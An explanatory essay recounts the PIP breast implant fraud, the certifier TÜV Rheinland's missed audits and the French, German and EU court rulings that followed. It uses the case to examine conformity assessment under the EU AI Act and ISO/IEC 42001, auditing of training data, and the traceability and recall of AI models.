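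PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they learned an audit was coming. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

The French medical products regulator found the gel when it inspected the factory in March 2010. By then, the implants were rupturing unusually often. The official report *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires* records that the regulator suspended sales on 29 March. PIP went into liquidation the next day.

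PIP had sold nearly a million of the implants worldwide. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at about 400,000, most of them in Latin America. France had 30,000 victims, more than half of whom had their implants removed. According to ANSM, the regulator's successor, a criminal court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other executives of fraud. In 2016 an appeal court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

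### The missing gel

PIP's own records could have exposed the fraud years earlier. In 2004 it made about 20,000 implants of the certified type but bought none of the approved Nusil gel. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP would have needed about six tonnes. It deleted records of unapproved gel purchases from its purchasing database but didn't add fake purchases of Nusil gel.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. They could have compared the gel purchases with the number of implants, or asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered. The second check resembles the one that exposed Wirecard, which was a question to the banks.

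TÜV Rheinland told the court that the comparison was difficult because an auditor would have had to separate one gel from many other materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' from 2002 to 2007. These are fair reasons for missing a 5% shortfall, but PIP had bought none of the main ingredient in 2004.

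TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts treated the company as a victim of PIP's fraud. It says the company's role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products.

### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

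The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes eight announced visits that TÜV Rheinland made to PIP between 1998 and 2008. During that period, TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records. However, the body had a "duty to be alert" and had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules.

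The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law decides when patients can claim compensation from them (*Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, official press summary, 2017). Schmitt lost her case in Germany in June 2017 because the lower court had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious.

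Under the ruling, a notified body had no duty to open PIP's purchase records until it had seen evidence against the company, yet some of the best evidence was in those records. French judges avoided this problem because TÜV Rheinland's auditors had already checked the purchasing department. The judges considered the missing gel to be evidence that should have prompted an unannounced visit.

### The French cases

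It took French courts ten years to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) summarises the first part of the dispute, which began in the commercial court at Toulon:

| Date | Court | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Toulon | TÜV Rheinland must pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No fault, so the 2013 ruling falls |
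| January 2017 | Toulon, in two further cases | TÜV Rheinland is liable, and owes each woman a provisional €3,000 |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | The 2015 decision was wrong, and Paris must hear the case again |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV Rheinland is liable to 13,456 women |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV Rheinland is liable, but only from September 2006 |
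| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | The finding of fault is final, and Lyon must decide the remaining questions |

One remaining question is which implants TÜV Rheinland has to pay for. The Aix court held it responsible for those sold since April 2001, although PIP changed the gel only in late 2002 and the court thought the auditors should have noticed in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent this part of the ruling back because its reasoning was contradictory. It also rejected the Paris court's later starting date.

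In February 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each in compensation, and their lawyers expected the decision to serve as a benchmark for others, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

TÜV Rheinland's lawyer complained that the courts were pursuing the company that checked the procedures when PIP had committed the deception. But PIP had no money left to pay victims, and a certifier that may have to compensate the public has a strong reason to check a manufacturer's figures against each other. None of the AI schemes covered so far makes its certifier pay people harmed by a false certificate.

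### Device law after PIP

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit device makers without warning at least once every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory but required them only once every five years. During such an audit, the notified body must test samples from the production line or the market.

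For the highest-risk devices, the regulation also requires notified bodies to check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a maker bought or produced matches the number of finished devices, which is almost exactly the check that would have caught PIP.

After the 2023 rulings, the French medical journal Prescrire still called the protection insufficient and expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect.

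### The same design in the AI Act

The AI Act applies CE marking to high-risk AI systems. Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for recording where training data came from, preparing and labelling it, and looking for gaps and biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

"Complete" here means that the data covers the people and situations the system will encounter, not that the provider has declared every file. Article 10 doesn't require copyright owners' permission, so a system trained on pirated medical textbooks could satisfy it.

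Article 17 requires a quality system, with written procedures for acquiring, labelling, filtering and storing data, testing the system, managing changes and reporting serious incidents. Article 43 determines who checks all this before sale:

| Type of high-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
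| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and the other listed uses | The provider |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require |

The CE mark on a program that screens job applicants will therefore rest on the company's own assessment. According to the Act's preamble, this is a first phase, justified because professional certifiers have little experience with such systems. That is a reasonable justification in 2026, but it will become a poor one if nobody pays certifiers to gain the experience. General-purpose models don't need a CE mark, so most chatbots won't carry one.

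A notified body that assesses a biometric system gets much better evidence than Fairly Trained's reviewers do. It has full access to the training, validation and test data, and it can demand more tests. As a last resort, it can examine the model's parameters. If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

The Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits, but its procedure for them doesn't mention unannounced ones. This omission matters less than it would have at PIP, because a developer can move a folder of novels in seconds after an auditor arrives, whereas hiding barrels of gel takes some warning. A cryptographic commitment to the training files, made before training starts, would be more useful than a surprise visit.

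### Dates, standards and assessors

Providers originally had to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products with their own safety laws. The 2026 amendments moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The delay gives the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, more time to write harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, but only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025. That October they released a draft standard for Article 17's quality system for public comment, but by the end of the year the Commission had cited no standard for the high-risk rules.

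When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it also blamed late progress in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Its public database, NANDO, lists notified bodies, so a buyer can check whether a certifier is designated for AI or only for other products, such as lifts or toys.

Private certifiers have started without waiting for the official standards. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the certification company CertX, partly to help assess compliance with the AI Act. They drew on 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and evaluated 95 technical methods for testing models. Their scheme had 62 objectives for human oversight and 36 for reliability, but they left data governance for a later step. A system could therefore have met every objective without a dedicated assessment of its training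 data.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A certifier checks whether the company has AI policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. Certificates normally last three years, with annual audits in between.

One of the standard's data controls calls for a documented process for recording where data came from. An auditor may check some of those records to see whether staff follow the process, but doesn't certify that every record is true or that the company had the right to use the data.

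Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under this standard. The certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI. No one can use it to find out whether Claude was trained on a particular novel or to check an answer Claude gives.

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, which included procedures for buying and checking the approved gel. Auditors found those procedures in order while the factory used something else. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar limit, because it covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the EU AI Act is about whether a particular product is safe and lawful. This is partly why European standard-writers are drafting a separate standard for Article 17 of the Act.

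### Where a model differs from an implant

Two implants from one batch differ slightly, but two model files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A test of one copy of the weights therefore applies to every exact copy.

An assessor's test results may no longer apply once the developer changes the weights or a customer changes the use. Suppose an assessor tests a hiring tool on applications for warehouse jobs in Germany, and a customer then fine-tunes it and uses it to select nurses in Spain. The original test is poor evidence about the new version, even if the product name and the CE mark haven't changed. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

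A chemist can also cut open one PIP implant and identify the gel, whereas nobody can open a model and read a list of its training data. Extracting long passages from a model can prove that a book was in the corpus, but no test can show that a book was absent in the way a laboratory test can show that an implant contains no industrial silicone.

Comparing purchases with output is also harder for training data than for implants. Every implant uses up gel, but a developer can copy a file for free and train on it many times. The nearest equivalent is to compare the amount of text declared with the amount the model processed. Open-1B's training log, for example, covers about 400 billion tokens. If a developer with the same log declared only 300 billion tokens and said it had used each once, an auditor should ask about the other 100 billion. The developer could avoid the question by claiming to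 have repeated some of the data, or by replacing licensed text with the same amount of pirated text.

### Traceability and recall

The comparison is more useful for tracing a fault after someone has found it. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence announced that it had refused the claims of 6,205 women because their papers didn't show that they had the implant model TÜV Rheinland had certified. TÜV Rheinland says later rulings made such refusals final. The Medical Devices Regulation now requires makers to supply most implants with a card that gives the patient the device's name and serial or batch number.

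Versioned dataset records could serve the same purpose for AI. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, it could not tell from the dataset which models had been trained on it. If every developer had recorded the hash of each dataset version alongside the hash of the weights trained on it, each could have searched its own records for affected models. Customers would also need to know which weights had produced the answers they relied on.

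The AI Act requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Its definition of a recall includes switching a system off. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and training data, even for a hiring tool that no notified body has reviewed. A job applicant who suspects discrimination can therefore complain to these authorities, but the presence of a musician's songs in the training data is unlikely to cause a malfunction that would prompt an inspection.

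A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes, whereas removing a faulty breast implant requires surgery. Repairing the model may be expensive, because the reliable way to remove a dataset's influence is to retrain from a point before the model first used it. If a bad dataset was introduced at step 60,000 of an 85,000-step run, the developer could return to the checkpoint saved there and repeat 25,000 steps, about 29% of the run. But developers usually shuffle their data, so some of the bad files would probably appear near the start, and the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run.

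Downloaded model weights are harder to recall than implants, since the developer may not know who has them and anyone can make more copies. The developer can publish the hash of the withdrawn file so that people with an exact copy can recognise it. A fine-tuned version has a different hash, so its users would need a record of the model it came from.
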